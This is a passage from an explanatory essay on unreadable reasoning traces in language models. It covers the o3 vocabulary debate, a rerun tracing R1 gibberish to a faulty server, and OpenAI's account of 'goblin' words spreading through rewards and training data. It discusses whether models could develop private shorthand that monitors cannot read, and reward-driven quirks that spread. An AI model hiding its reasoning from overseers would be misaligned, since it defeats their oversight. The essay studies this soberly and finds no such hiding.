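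That is a fair criticism of the argument, but Schoen also has evidence from outside OpenAI. DeepSeek reported poor readability in R1-Zero, which it trained by reinforcement learning without first showing it examples of good reasoning. Meta described gibberish that became rarer early in the training of one of its models, and could become more common later because some gibberish traces had led to correct answers. These reports show that rewarding results can produce unreadable text. They are weaker evidence on whether the text is useful shorthand, and Meta's account is at least as consistent with the gibberish being an accidental by-product.

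OpenAI's later models are harder to count as separate evidence. GPT-5 uses some of the same words as o3, including "marinade", but 1a3orn suspects that OpenAI trained the GPT-5 models partly on o3's traces. If so, the overlap is unsurprising. In GPT-5.3-Codex, a newer programming model, 0.55 per cent of the reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, about 34 times the figure for GPT-5, and the foreign words often made sense in context.

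1a3orn also looked for the beginnings of a new language in DeepSeek V3.2, whose developer penalises long traces. The model's sentences became clipped as it worked, and it abbreviated the names of animals in logic puzzles. The abbreviations saved no tokens, although they looked like compression. "Dog" is one token and "Dg" is two. One abbreviated passage took 92 tokens, but 89 when 1a3orn wrote the words out in full.

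DeepSeek V3.2 also mixed Chinese phrases into its English, and one phrase contained the wrong character for a word. The wrong character sounds the same as the right one, so a person typing Chinese phonetically could easily confuse them. Since a language model doesn't type, it most likely copied the mistake from people's hurried notes, along with the abbreviations. This is good evidence against an invented code in DeepSeek V3.2, but it doesn't explain how "scoreboard" changed its meaning in o3.

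1a3orn at first suspected that the published o3 traces were rare examples chosen for their strangeness. After seeing the word frequencies, 1a3orn accepted that the odd words are very common, though the complete transcripts people have read may still be unrepresentative.

The two sides disagree less about o3 than their long argument might suggest. nostalgebraist accepts that removing all the odd words would probably harm the model, because it has learned to work with them. Neither side has found another reader the words were meant for, or an attempt to hide anything. Schoen has the stronger case about what happened inside o3, because the shift in meaning showed up across checkpoints, but the critics argue more convincingly that this need not happen to every capable model. How often it would happen without corrective training depends on details that most companies don't disclose.

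### Unreadable reasoning from a faulty server

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, a 2025 paper by Jose, provided some of the evidence against the critics. Jose gave R1 and other models difficult science questions and had GPT-4o score their traces, with higher scores for less readable text. R1 averaged 4.30, and some of its traces degenerated into fragments such as "takeoffwhetherdenumg".

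nostalgebraist had read many R1 traces and found almost all of them fluent. Jose had used OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to companies running the model on their own servers. nostalgebraist knew that a badly configured server could make R1 produce "token soup", a jumble of almost random tokens, in its final answers as well as its reasoning. An unreadable trace from such a server would be a fault in the serving, with no bearing on what R1 learned in training.

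Jose replied that he had considered the servers. Some had returned readable traces, but those were labelled as running a quantised copy of R1, which stores its numbers with less precision to save memory. When he kept only servers without that label, he still found unreadable traces fairly consistently. Excluding the labelled servers was a reasonable precaution if the labels were a good guide to quality.

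In April 2026, nostalgebraist reran Jose's code using the provider Novita instead of Targon, which had handled the original requests (*R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, 2026). As far as nostalgebraist could tell, both providers used the same kind of quantisation.

| | Targon (Jose's data) | Novita (rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
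| Partly correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No trace from Novita scored above 5, whereas Jose's paper reported that 29 per cent of R1's traces scored 7 or higher. Using the same data, nostalgebraist could reproduce only about 20 per cent.

The correctness scores are useful because they do not depend on judgments about what text is readable. If the strange traces had contained an efficient private language, we might expect the server that produced them to have done better, but it did worse. The difference in incorrect answers is about three standard errors if all answers are treated as independent, though the true uncertainty is somewhat larger because the same questions were answered repeatedly.

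nostalgebraist also compared the questions on which Targon's traces had been least readable. Targon got 78 per cent of its answers to those questions wrong, compared with 48 per cent for Novita. This comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because it selects questions on which Targon had a bad run and then judges Targon by that same run. The overall figures don't have this problem.

Jose called the rerun "pretty convincing" and accepted that faulty servers had contaminated his results. He wrote that he should have tested each provider's accuracy instead of relying on labels, and that some of the paper's claims no longer had good evidence. He had also heard that the grader gave high scores to some reasoning that was merely hard to follow.

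Jose still maintained that Targon's lower accuracy does not prove its strange text was useless, because an unreadable passage can help a model even if a readable one would help it more. In a separate experiment with 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, he had found little overall relationship between readability and correct answers. He also thought his results for Qwen models might depend less on the server, but was not confident. nostalgebraist agreed that the rerun had not tested whether the gibberish was more helpful than stopping early, but suspected it was not.

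DeepSeek no longer offers R1 through its own service, so there is no official version to compare with. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes another researcher's trouble reproducing unreadable traces in open models. The readability scores changed with the model that did the grading, and some graders may have penalised Chinese words that made sense in context. In one test with QwQ, a Qwen model, starting from a less readable trace seemed to improve the answers, but the advantage disappeared once the researcher accounted for the trace's length.

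A basic check of the server would have caught most of this early. Gao and colleagues had already found, using Llama models, that a service's copy of a model may not write like the original. Anyone who finds gibberish in an open model can run the same questions through a second provider in an afternoon, and should do so before theorizing about what the gibberish means.

### Where the goblins came from

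OpenAI did trace the cause of one strange habit, its models' growing use of the words "goblin" and "gremlin". After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed several uses of the two words asked colleagues to include them in their check. They found that "goblin" had become 175 per cent more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52 per cent more common. Use of the words rose again with GPT-5.4.

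ChatGPT's mentions of goblins had features that could easily make a monitor suspicious, though no one seems to have taken them for a code. The word "goblin" was rare, it spread from one model to the next, and its use was concentrated among a small group of users. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that these users had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. The setting produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

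The system prompt for the personality included an instruction to use playful language, which partly explained the pattern, but it did not mention goblins. OpenAI compared outputs from training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style was higher for the outputs with those words in 76.2 per cent of the datasets. If the words had no effect on the reward, one would expect about half. Comparing outputs for the same task was important because otherwise the difference might have come from higher rewards for tasks about fantasy games.

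This did not explain why goblins also appeared without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI tracked outputs with and without the prompt during training and found that creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in each, although only the Nerdy outputs received the reward. The habit had spread beyond the conditions in which the model learned it. OpenAI then found many mentions of goblins in the examples it had used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. Since models write some of those examples, a rewarded quirk can enter the training data and become stronger in the next model.

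The same process could explain why GPT-5 shares words with o3, though OpenAI has published no such audit for "marinade" or "vantage".

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy setting. This fits the theory that the habit was already in the training data. The cleanest test would be to train the same model twice, once with the reward and once without it, but OpenAI does not report doing this.

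The account also doesn't explain why the reward favoured creatures. Some users say they noticed goblins in April 2025, months before GPT-5.1, and OpenAI accepts that the habit may have started before the company's first measurements. The reward may therefore have strengthened an existing habit instead of creating one.

OpenAI then searched for other words that had spread in the same way. It found "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", but most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate.
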